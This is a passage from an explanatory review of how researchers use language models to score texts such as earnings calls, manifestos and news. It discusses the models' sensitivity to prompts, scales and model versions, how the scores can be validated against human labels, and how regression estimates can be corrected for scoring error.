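| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
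| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |
| Developer of the model | 0.76 |

Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who tests one model from each developer therefore still doesn't know whether next year's version would give the same ranking. The effect of prompt wording may be smaller than it looks, because that row also includes random error. For GPT-4o, random error alone lowered the figure to 0.89.

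### Scores that bunch at certain numbers

Models also use rating scales unevenly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models score survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding, all on a scale from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. One possible reason is that some numbers are much more common in the training data. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent.

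Bunching has little effect on how texts rank but distorts the distances between their scores. On the advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had nearly the same rank correlation with human judgments (0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 compared with 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1). This would affect a regression that uses the scores as numbers, and researchers could not detect the problem from the rank correlation.

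Licht and colleagues tested two ways around the problem. One is to show the model two texts and ask which is more negative. A statistical model then finds the scores z that best fit all the answers, assuming that text i beats text j with probability

P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of the time.

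The other way is to ask for a score directly and weight the possible scores by the model's probabilities, as with the star ratings for research articles. According to Licht and colleagues, comparisons work better than recording the model's preferred number, and probability weighting works better still. For Qwen 2.5 72B, with five worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Texts | Rank correlation, weighted | Rank correlation, comparisons | Typical error, weighted | Typical error, comparisons |
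|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration survey answers | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Campaign advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Congressional statements | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Weighting gave the better ranking every time, but pairwise comparisons had smaller errors on two of the three sets. The smaller errors may come from the benchmark, since Licht and colleagues also calculated the human scores from pairwise comparisons, using the same formula.

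Comparisons also take a lot of computation. The 1,946 earnings calls form almost 1.9 million pairs. Comparing each call with only 20 others is enough for a rough scale, but the model still has to process every call 20 times.

Weighting the possible scores by their probabilities takes only one query per text, but few hosted models give access to those probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90 percent of the texts at least one of the nine possible scores was missing. With such a model, researchers have to average repeated runs instead. Neither method helps much when the model is nearly certain of one number, as Llama 3.3 70B often was.

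### Sixteen scales for the same text

Changing the rating scale can change a score even when the question stays the same. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested 16 rating scales in October. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and either were centered on zero or had no negative values. Five recent low-cost models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

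Jo and colleagues rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1 and divided that range into equal low, middle and high bands. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20 percent of texts into a different band. Sentiment scores were again the most stable, with 8 to 10 percent of reviews changing bands, compared with 13 to 15 percent of the news sentences and 29 to 40 percent of the comments.

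Toxicity scores were so unstable largely because some scales included negative numbers. When the models could use decimals, they put 47 to 52 percent of comments in the high band on scales centered on zero, but only 12 to 22 percent on scales without negative values. The models apparently treated 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt assigned that meaning to the bottom of the scale. On a scale from −1 to +1, a mildly toxic comment might get 0.4, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts as highly toxic. Jo and colleagues sensibly recommend starting at zero for any construct that runs from absent to strong. By that rule, −1 to +1 suits sentiment or planned investment, and 0 to 1 suits political risk.

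Rounding makes some of the average shift of 0.10 unavoidable. A three-point scale without decimals allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, so rounding alone would move evenly spread scores by 0.125 on average. When Jo and colleagues switched between decimals and whole numbers on three-point scales, scores moved by 0.146, and rounding accounts for most of that. On 21-point scales, rounding would move scores by only about 0.01, but they still moved by 0.078.

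Random error may explain part of the rest. Jo and colleagues ran the models at their recommended or default settings, which meant a temperature of 1 for the open models, and did not subtract the variation between identical runs. But random error can't explain the toxicity result, because it would not push half of the comments into the high band on only one type of scale.

More detailed instructions did not help. Adding a rubric that broke each construct into several dimensions changed the average sensitivity by less than 0.01. Letting the three open models reason for longer reduced it slightly.

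### Does rewording the prompt matter?

Studies of prompt wording seem to contradict each other. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that a model's labels are highly sensitive to wording, even when the prompts mean the same thing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rewrote a prompt about investors in several ways. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. By contrast, Asirvatham and colleagues tried 100 wordings, some in Shakespearean prose, and found almost no effect.

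One explanation is that they changed different parts of the prompt. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) points out that the 100 wordings varied only the text around the task. Changing what the model has to decide can have a different effect, as the job ratings by Henseke and colleagues show. But this can't be the whole explanation, because turning verbs into nouns isn't supposed to change the task either.

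The studies also measured different things. Asirvatham and colleagues looked at correlations, which stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount. The investor study looked at percentages, which can change a lot after such a shift. Suppose a model's underlying scores for 100 texts are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and it answers "yes" above 0.5. If a new wording raises every score by 0.05, the correlation between the old and new scores is 1, but 25 texts switch from "no" to "yes". Graded scores averaged over many chunks should therefore be less sensitive to wording than yes-or-no labels for single texts. Rewording is also a greater risk for a study that reports the percentage of companies planning to invest than for one that ranks the companies.

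Models may also differ, but these studies vary the model, the construct and the test together, so the effect of each is unclear. For a particular project, testing the wording directly is easier. Scoring 200 texts twice with each of five wordings shows how much the wordings disagree beyond random error.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested hypotheses for which no real difference existed, to measure how easily a search through models and prompts can produce a false result. In 94.4 percent of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Scores don't have to be very unstable for this to happen, since 56 independent tests at the 5 percent level also have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

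Henseke and colleagues leave less room for such a search by reporting every estimate for each of nine models. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022 with all nine, although it was already narrowing before then. After they allowed for remote work, the link between exposure and job vacancies was significantly positive with seven models and slightly negative with the other two.

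## How can researchers show that a score measures what they claim?

Different models and prompts can produce the same wrong score, so researchers also need evidence from outside the models. The easiest comparison is with an established measure, but when the two differ, it is often unclear which to believe.

In *From Transcripts to Insights*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had GPT-3.5 describe the political risks it found in each company's earnings calls. The score was the length of the description relative to the length of the call. In their example, SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company whose shares also trade in the US, scored near the top of all companies in 2018. It scored zero on a standard word-list measure, which counts political phrases within ten words of "risk" or a related word.

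South Korea's National Assembly was then discussing whether to separate handset sales from phone contracts, and analysts asked the managers about it. Kim and colleagues treat the zero as a failure of the word list, because the model detected a risk that nobody on the call had described as political risk. The zero is wrong if political risk means exposure to political decisions, but it may be right if the term means risk that managers and analysts explicitly discuss. Boustanifar and Mansouri used the narrower definition. Their prompt requires a score of exactly 0 unless the text explicitly refers to political risk, and it rules out outside knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues asked the model for its own judgment.

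The high score is also questionable. In the excerpts of the model's output that Kim and colleagues print, the handset proposal comes up several times, and each repetition raises the score.

Across all calls, the model's political risk score has a correlation of 0.12 with the word-list score and 0.48 with the same model's climate risk score. Two measures of political risk should normally agree more closely than a measure of political risk and one of climate risk. Some of the overlap between political and climate risk is real, since environmental regulation counts as both. But the model may also write more about some calls than others, whatever the risk. The correlations can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers need people to apply a written definition to the transcripts.

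### Errors in the definition and errors in applying it

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) separates errors in the definition from errors in applying it, as Dell and Rambachan do. Suppose a researcher studies how peaceful protests affect elections. If the definition doesn't mention violence, a coder who labels a riot as a protest has followed the instructions, but the label is wrong for this study. If the definition excludes violence and the model labels the riot as a protest anyway, the model has misapplied it.

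Established datasets also define protests differently. ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters. Another dataset, ACE, requires "a large number" of people and includes riots. Whether a model is right can therefore depend on which definition is used.

Human coders tend to expose gaps in a definition by asking questions, such as whether labor strikes count, while a language model usually just returns a label. Halterman and Keith simulated the effect of such gaps with 10,000 events, in which peaceful protest raised the outcome by 1 and violence lowered it by 5. They corrected the model's labels with 1,000 human labels that followed the definition perfectly. The estimated effect of protest was right on average when the definition was complete, but biased when it didn't mention violence, even if the model made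 no mistakes. The bias remained because the human labels also counted riots as protests.

Narrowing a definition can change a score greatly. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT rate invented tweets about the beauty of wildlife for how "pro environment" they were. The tweets averaged 85 out of 100 without a definition and 6 with a definition limited to clean energy. Both scores are reasonable, but only one can measure what the researcher meant by the term.

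Halterman and Keith suggest two ways to tell whether a definition is complete enough. Experts in the field can check that it covers everything that matters for the study. Alternatively, two experts can apply it independently, using only the written text, and see whether they agree almost perfectly. The second test can miss a gap if both experts fill it with the same unstated assumption.

### What each check can rule out

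| Check | A good result makes this unlikely | It leaves this open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human raters | The model often misapplies the definition | The definition is wrong, or the raters share the model's mistakes |
| Agreement with another measure | The score is mostly noise | Both measures contain the same error |
| Low agreement with a related construct | The score only captures something more general, such as optimism | The score captures neither construct well |
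| Prediction of a later outcome | The score is unrelated to the outcome | It predicts the outcome for some other reason |
| Movement around known events | The average score ignores major changes | Scores for single documents are wrong |
| Reading the model's explanations | The model scored the wrong subject | It overlooked a passage |
| Hiding names and dates | The score depends on an obvious clue to identity | The model recognizes the company from the remaining text |
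| Texts from after the training cutoff | The model remembered the outcome | It relied on general knowledge instead of the text |

Most studies run only one or two of these checks. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 articles from leading journals and found 50 tasks, in 27 papers, in which a language model measured a social concept. The papers report no check for 8 of these tasks and only one kind of check for another 28. For 29 tasks, the researchers did not define the concept beyond a word or short phrase.

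Researchers usually compared scores with human labels or another accepted measure, but these checks were often weak. Eight tasks used a ready-made tool as the standard, such as a word-counting program, and in six of them the researchers had not tested the tool on their own kind of text. Some samples were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If a label applies to 2 percent of posts, a random sample of 50 contains one example on average. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) adds that even a close match with human labels doesn't show that a model tracks the intended concept.

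### A thousand comparisons with human labels

The largest comparison with human labels is in Asirvatham and colleagues' paper introducing GABRIEL, the free scoring toolkit. OpenAI paid for the research, two of the three authors worked there at the time, and the models they tested are OpenAI's.

They began with about 317,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. They kept those with human labels and permissive licenses, then had GPT pick out the complete sets of labeled texts, which left 338 datasets. From these they created more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks with up to 200 texts each, such as deciding whether a political speech is anti-immigration. Selecting the data by fixed rules made it harder to choose only favorable examples.

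In the median task, the best models agreed with the human label on 85 percent of texts. For the middle half of the tasks, agreement ranged from just over 70 to nearly 95 percent. In the weakest tenth, it was around 50 percent or lower, which is no better than a coin toss when the correct label is "yes" for half of the texts. A researcher doesn't know in advance where in this range a new task will fall.

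Asirvatham and colleagues also conclude that GPT is "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". This conclusion rests mainly on a smaller test with 23 attributes that several people had rated. They correlated the model's ratings with the average human rating, and each person's ratings with the average of the other people's ratings. GPT-5 did significantly better than a typical person on 13 attributes and significantly worse on 3, with no clear difference on the other 7.

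However, 21 of the 23 attributes come from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions year by year. The model received only a country and a year, such as the US in 1823, so these attributes tested its knowledge of history. Only the other two, the formality of single sentences and the politeness of online comments, required it to read a text. GPT-5 did worse than people on formality and better on politeness. The test is therefore weak evidence that a model can match people at scoring a manifesto or an earnings call.

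Their test of 100 prompt wordings also shows more variation than the overall conclusion suggests. The average correlation with scores from the standard wording was 0.98 for a speech's focus on foreign policy but 0.76 for isolationism. When they reworded the definitions instead, the average correlation for anger towards the other party was only 0.64, perhaps because few of the speech excerpts contained such anger.

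### When can a model replace a human annotator?

An accuracy of 85 percent may be excellent if people often disagree on the task and poor if they never do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual people. The test needs at least three annotators, all of whom label the same random sample of about 50 to 100 items.

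1. Set one annotator aside, for example Ana.
2. For each item, measure how close the model and Ana each come to the remaining annotators. If the others gave 3 and 4, the model 3.5 and Ana 5, the typical distance (the root mean squared error) is 0.5 for the model and 1.58 for Ana, so the model is closer.
3. Calculate ρ_model, the share of items on which the model is at least as close as Ana, and ρ_Ana, the share on which Ana is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
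4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_Ana − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people. Suppose an expert, Ana, is closer on 30 percent of items, the model is closer on 20 percent, and they tie on the rest. Ties count for both, so ρ_Ana is 0.8 and ρ_model is 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model would need more than 130 items to win this comparison, even before the correction for several tests.

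Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. In their main table, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. No model passed on comparisons of chatbot conversations or on ratings of summaries, although two passed on the summaries after the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt. Results also differed within datasets, so a pass applies only to the attribute and kind of material tested. On the skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on features related to color, but they struggled with shape.

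The ratings of summaries show a weakness in the test. Mistral's small model was at least as close as a randomly chosen expert on 62 percent of items, the best result of the six models, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54, yet it was at least as close on only 48 percent of items. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings. A model that nearly always returns the most common score can do well on this test without telling the texts apart, just as it can on exact agreement between runs. Earnings calls have the same problem, since about three quarters of the chunks in the study by Jha and colleagues scored zero. Researchers should therefore also report the correlation and include enough chunks with nonzero human scores.

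The test also can't detect a mistake that all the annotators make. For numerical scores, a model does best on this test by always returning the annotators' average, so a model that avoids a shared mistake would do worse.

Many projects divide the texts among a large group of annotators, which makes it hard to compare the model with each person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) solves this by repeatedly drawing several human labels for each item and replacing one of them with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed group isn't meaningfully lower than agreement among people alone. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

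### Outcomes, events and explanations

Kim and colleagues tested their scores by using them to predict how much a company's share price would fluctuate after the call. For each risk, they had the model write a summary limited to what the call contained and an assessment that could also draw on the model's general knowledge. Both predicted the fluctuations, but the assessments were better predictors.

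The better predictor is useful for an investor, but it contains information from outside the earnings call, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure what managers disclosed. For one call, the model found no climate risk to summarize, yet its assessment listed energy consumption and electronic waste, which would apply to almost any chipmaker.

Asirvatham and colleagues ran a similar test for American counties. GPT searched the web for information about people's spending habits in each county and ranked the counties by willingness to borrow. The ranking correlated with average credit scores, which had not been published when the models were trained. So the ranking contains real information, but not necessarily about attitudes to borrowing. The definition of willingness to borrow mentions payday loans and juggling several credit cards, so the ranking may partly reflect poverty,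 which would also predict low credit scores.

Researchers make a more convincing case when they predict an outcome that has the same definition as the score, as Jha and colleagues did with the finance chiefs' survey. They can also add the most likely alternative explanation, such as income in the county example, to the regression and check whether the score still predicts the outcome.

Comparing a score with known events is a weaker test. Kim and colleagues' average political risk score rose in 2020, with the pandemic and the US election, and again in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. A fall in both years would have been suspicious. But it is easy to find a matching event after the fact, and the climate risk score also rose in early 2020 and early 2022. Changes over time that all companies share account for only 4.5 percent of the variation in the political risk assessments, so this check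 leaves almost all the differences between calls untested. The check is stronger if researchers name in advance which events should move the score and which shouldn't.

Reading the model's explanations can reveal problems that such averages hide. Kim and colleagues read some of these explanations and confirmed that they dealt with the right subject. But the AI risk assessment they print for Microsoft is mostly about the company's leading position, strong demand and growing revenue, and says little about risk. Because the score depends on the assessment's length, every sentence of praise raised Microsoft's risk score. Researchers should therefore check that the explanations fit the definition of what is being scored, not just the topic.

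### Did the score come from the text?

A model may also base a score partly on what it learned about the author in training or infers about them. Researchers can help detect this by hiding names and using texts from after the training cutoff, as in the investment study. Kim and colleagues' risk scores still predicted share price fluctuations for calls from January 2022 to March 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The model can't simply have memorized these outcomes, but it could still have used general knowledge about industries.

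Asirvatham and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the human labels by comparing their accuracy on datasets published before and after each model's training cutoff. They found no significant difference for any model. Small models, which can store less, did almost as well as large ones. These results are good evidence that memorized labels don't explain the high accuracy, but they don't rule out that a model remembers what later happened to a company.

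Researchers tested whether GPT infers one attribute from another. They generated 1,000 speeches by fictional Labour politicians, none of which mentioned the environment, then added a pro-environment paragraph to each. GPT gave the original speeches an average of 2.2 out of 100 for being pro-environment, even though it scored them 94 for being left-wing. With the added paragraph, the average pro-environment score rose to 93.5. GPT therefore didn't rate speeches as pro-environment just because they were left-wing.

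The result was less clear with real material. When the researchers removed the environmental content from reports on local business rules, scores for strict environmental regulation fell by 81 percent. They attribute much of the rest to environmental passages that the removal had missed, and estimate a corrected score as

t = y − s + δr

where y is the score of the original text, s is the score after the removal, r is the amount of relevant content still left, and δ converts that amount into points on the scale. Suppose a report scores 60 at first and 15 after the removal, and leftover passages explain 10 of those 15 points. The remaining 5 points are inference, so the corrected score is 55.

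The same method would work well for earnings calls. A researcher can delete every sentence about investment and score the call again. If a growing company still scores 0.5, the model is inferring investment plans from growth. But deleting all the evidence makes the test easy, because the model only has to detect that the topic is missing. Inference is more likely when a vague remark remains, such as "we will keep supporting our growth". The researcher can test for this by putting the same vague sentence into an optimistic call and a gloomy one and comparing the scores.

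### Rebuilding the text from its label

Whenever researchers compare a model's labels with people's, they assume that the human labels are good. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a test that doesn't need human labels. If a label captures what matters about a passage, a model should be able to write a similar passage from the label.

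1. The model labels the original passage, for example as "negative".
2. The model writes 100 new passages that fit the label. The prompt also describes the topic, length and style of the original.
3. Another model converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program calculates how similar the original is to the new passages on average.
4. The researcher generates more passages from the same label and repeats the calculation with each of them in place of the original. This gives the range of similarity to expect if the label is correct. The label fails if the original falls into the lowest 5 percent of that range.

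The test has two preconditions. The model must return the intended label at least 90 percent of the time when it labels its own passages, and passages for different labels must differ in meaning.

Hansen first tried the method on five passages. All five passed when the labels were positive, neutral and negative, but only three passed with five levels of sentiment, and two with the labels "clear" and "vague". Some results were close, such as a passage from a bank's annual filing that had a similarity of 0.623 when the cutoff was 0.620. The generated negative passages had a similarity of 0.596 to the generated neutral ones, so most of the similarity comes from topic and style and very little from the label.

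The test can be circular because the same model labels and writes. If the model swapped positive and negative in both tasks, the errors would cancel out and every label would pass. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, which is reasonable for sentiment. The same error in both tasks is more plausible for other constructs. For example, a model that does not distinguish investment plans from growth could label a growing company as planning to invest, and then write about growth when prompted for a passage about planned investment.

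The second precondition should detect a model that writes positive passages whatever the label. But as Hansen describes it, a model that ignored the labels would pass about 95 percent of the time, because the cutoff comes from comparing passages for the same two labels as the result being tested. In one example, "negative" and "mostly negative" passages counted as different, although the model labeled only 7 percent of its own "mostly negative" passages as "mostly negative". The first precondition detected that problem, but it would miss a model that wrote only positive passages and labeled them all as negative.

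Hansen then applied the test to 200 sentences from financial news. The model's labels passed for 82 percent of the sentences on which human raters had all agreed, and for 68 percent of those on which they had often disagreed. They matched the human labels for 92 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second. Some of the model's positive and negative labels passed where people had chosen "neutral", which Hansen takes as a sign that the model captures economic meaning that people miss. But a pass shows only that the model uses the label consistently, so it can't establish that.

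The method is also unsuitable for many scores given to long documents. An earnings call might mention investment in two sentences out of 200. Nobody could rebuild the call from an investment score, so a correct score would probably fail the test. Hansen's test is more useful for screening labels of short passages that are mainly about the construct.

### Should researchers check chunks or whole documents?

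Accurate chunk scores can still produce a wrong document score, so researchers need to validate the document scores too, even though reading a full 8,000-word call takes about half an hour. Suppose managers say in one chunk that they will spend $100 million more in North America, and in another that they will save $300 million by canceling a European factory. The model and the human raters both score the chunks at 0.5 and −0.5. The average is 0, or "no change", although the company plans to spend $200 million less.

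Raters who see only one chunk are missing the same context as the model. When a chunk boundary cuts off the condition attached to a spending plan, both the raters and the model will score the plan as an increase, so comparing their scores will not reveal the error.

Repetition causes another problem in the risk scores of Kim and colleagues, who join the model's texts for all the chunks of a call. An accurate 80-word description of one regulation gives a 5,000-word call a score of 0.016. If the regulation comes up in four chunks and the model describes it each time, the score is 0.064, about five times the average for all calls. Kim and colleagues interpret repetition as a sign that the risk is important. This interpretation makes sense if several analysts asked about the risk, but less sense if a chunk boundary split one discussion.

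A label can also be valid for part of a text but not for the whole. Hansen found that the label "negative" passed the test for a single Reddit comment about mortgage rates. The model gave the same label to a longer exchange that included the comment and several sarcastic replies, but there the label failed.

The main validation sample should therefore consist of whole documents, scored by people who use the written definition and don't see the model's scores. It also has to be large enough to estimate the agreement precisely. If the model's scores for 50 calls have a correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.88. With 100 calls, it runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. A smaller sample of chunks helps to locate errors. If the chunk scores match the human ratings but the document scores don't, the likely cause is the aggregation rule or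 missing context.

The sample should also match the comparison in the study. A score can distinguish software companies from mining companies and still miss changes within a single company. If the regression compares each company with itself over time, raters can read two calls from the same company and decide in which one it announces the larger increase in investment. If the call with the higher score matches the raters' choice only slightly more than half the time, the scores are unsuitable for that regression, even if they correlate well with human ratings across all companies.

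## What do scoring errors do to a study's results, and can they be corrected?

Suppose a researcher regresses companies' later spending on a score for planned investment. In the earlier variance example, differences in the construct made up 62.5 percent of the variance of the scores (1.0 of 1.6). If the rest is error that has nothing to do with the construct or with anything else that affects spending, then

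estimated slope = true slope × V_construct / (V_construct + V_error)

and a true slope of 1 appears as 0.625. Economists call this shrinkage *attenuation*. It happens because some companies have high scores only because of a large positive error, and they don't spend more than others. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of 0.625.

The loss is smaller when a study reports the effect of one standard deviation of the score, because the errors also spread the scores out. In the example, that effect is 0.625 × √1.6 = 0.79 instead of 1. The loss is larger when the regression compares each company with itself over time. If only 0.3 of the construct's variance is change within companies, but all of the error varies from call to call, the slope falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33, the construct's share of the score variance within companies.

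If the score is the outcome, as in a study of whether a tax cut raised planned investment, scoring errors unrelated to the tax cut don't bias the slope but do make the estimate less precise.

### Errors that push the estimate up or down

Unrelated error can hide an effect, but it can't create or reverse one. Other errors can. If C is the covariance between the scoring error and the other causes of the outcome, and the error is still unrelated to the construct, the estimate becomes

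estimated slope = (true slope × V_construct + C) / V_score

With the same variances as before:

| True slope | C | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 |

Document length is a likely source of such errors. As explained earlier, scoring each call by its highest chunk tends to give longer calls higher scores, even if nobody mentions investment. If large companies hold longer calls, they will seem to plan more investment. Language can also cause such errors, for example if a model scores Hungarian manifestos less accurately than English ones and the outcome also differs between the two countries.

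Boustanifar and Mansouri found that scores from their seven models differed more for larger and faster-growing companies, and for calls with more forward-looking language. This suggests that the errors are not spread evenly across companies, though it doesn't show that they are biased in one direction. Controlling for size and growth would account for little of the variation in how much the scores differed, because all the characteristics they measured, together with the construct, industry and quarter, explained only 20 percent of it.

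With yes-or-no labels, the balance between false positives and false negatives also matters. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* distinguishes attenuation from the bias that arises when the two don't cancel out. If 10 percent of chunks announce a cut, and a model misses 20 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will report cuts in 12.5 percent of chunks.

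#### A trend that depended on the attachments

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows how errors that are more common in some years than in others can distort a trend. Four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports of American companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. Between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, the share of reports with such a limit rose by about 13 percentage points when Gun counted only the main body of each report, but by less than 8 points when he also counted the loan contracts attached to some reports. Leaving out the attachments had hidden more limits in the early years than in the later ones.

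Agreement between the models did not reveal the error. Across the whole sample, counting the attachments raised the share of reports each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points.

Gun then had newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read 420 of the reports in full and settled their disagreements himself. He estimates that all four original models missed about one in eight of the reports that contained a limit. All 16 shared misses in this sample came from rules the models had in common. In one case, all four found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break. Their quotes left out the page number and header, so the program could not find the quotes in the text and discarded all four answers. The newer models may also have missed some limits, so the true share of misses could be higher.

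#### What summaries leave out or add

Models can also lose information before scoring begins. LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, a 2026 paper by Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal. The 2026 paper studies errors of omission, where a model drops information from the source, and errors of injection, where it adds information that wasn't there. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, summarize the risk sections of annual reports and the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024.

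Omitted risks and added risks affect a regression differently. If a model omits half of the risks in every report, the risk score is half as large as it should be and its estimated slope is twice as large, the opposite of attenuation. If the summary has room for only five risks, a company with fifteen gets the same score as one with five. If the model adds risks typical of the industry, the score partly measures the company's industry.

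*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives an example from a Lockheed Martin earnings call. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented the Golden Dome missile defense project as a main source of new growth but left out a warning about older helicopter and missile programs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary kept the warning and noted that nobody could yet put a figure on Golden Dome. A third model's judgment of the stock was neutral when it was given the source text or DeepSeek's summary, but optimistic when it was given GPT's. This single example doesn't show how often such omissions change a score.

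### When can scores replace human measurements?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, prove that a model can safely replace a researcher's ideal measurement in every possible study only if it gives exactly the same result for every text. The ideal measurement is the one the researcher would make with unlimited time, such as by reading every document carefully. Even a highly accurate model can bias a study's results. Suppose a model's errors never exceed 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it scores every bill from a Democrat 0.05 too high and every bill from a Republican 0.05 too low. If there is no true difference between the parties, the study will still find one of 0.10.

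For a single regression with the score as the outcome, the errors only have to be unrelated to the explanatory variables. But a researcher can't check this without some human measurements.

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much the choice of model and prompt matters in two applications. In the first, they used five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, to label financial headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral, and then related the labels to share returns. For returns over ten days, the middle 90 percent of the coefficients on a positive headline ranged from −1.58 to 1.19, while the average return was 0.59. This range probably exaggerates the problem, because the regression also included the label multiplied by the model's rating of the news's importance. The coefficient therefore describes a positive headline with an importance of zero.

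In the second application, four models labeled the topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress. With nearly every combination of model and prompt, Senate bills were 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points more likely to be about public lands. But for bills about government operations, the difference between Democratic and other sponsors ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 points, so whether there seemed to be a difference could depend on the model.

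### Correcting the estimate with a validation sample

Ludwig and colleagues recommend an old remedy from econometrics. The researcher has people score a random sample of the texts, measures how the model's errors relate to the explanatory variable, and subtracts the result:

corrected slope = slope from the model's scores − slope from the model's errors

The first slope comes from the texts that only the model scored. For the second, the researcher subtracts the human score from the model's score for each text in the validation sample and regresses this difference on the same explanatory variable.

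Suppose a researcher compares planned investment at large and small companies. The model scores 2,000 calls, half from each group, and people also score another 200.

| | Large companies | Small companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average score, 2,000 calls | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model's average error, 200 calls | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Corrected | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

More than half of the apparent difference was scoring error, perhaps because large companies' calls are longer.

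The researcher could have used only the 200 human scores, but the estimate would usually be less precise. Suppose the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are unrelated to the human scores. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected difference then runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. With the human scores alone, an estimate of 0.08 would have an interval from about 0 to 0.16. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead, the two intervals would be almost equally wide.

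When the score is the explanatory variable, the researcher has to correct both parts of the slope: the score's covariance with the outcome and the score's variance. In the second row of the earlier table, these are 1.3 and 1.6, which gives a slope of 0.81. If the validation sample shows that the model's scores overstate the covariance by 0.3 and the variance by 0.6, the corrected slope is (1.3 − 0.3) / (1.6 − 0.6) = 1. This correction is less stable in small samples, because a small error in the denominator can change the result a lot.

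#### How well it works

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on the bills, whose topics trained people had already labeled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and checked how often the 95 percent confidence interval contained the result based on human labels for all 10,000 bills. They did this for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The table shows the median combination and the 5th percentile, below which the worst 5 percent of combinations fall.

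| Model | Uncorrected: median | Uncorrected: 5th percentile | Corrected: median | Corrected: 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

With GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the uncorrected results were usually fine, but researchers without human labels can't tell whether their study is an exception. The corrected estimates had smaller errors, on average, than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

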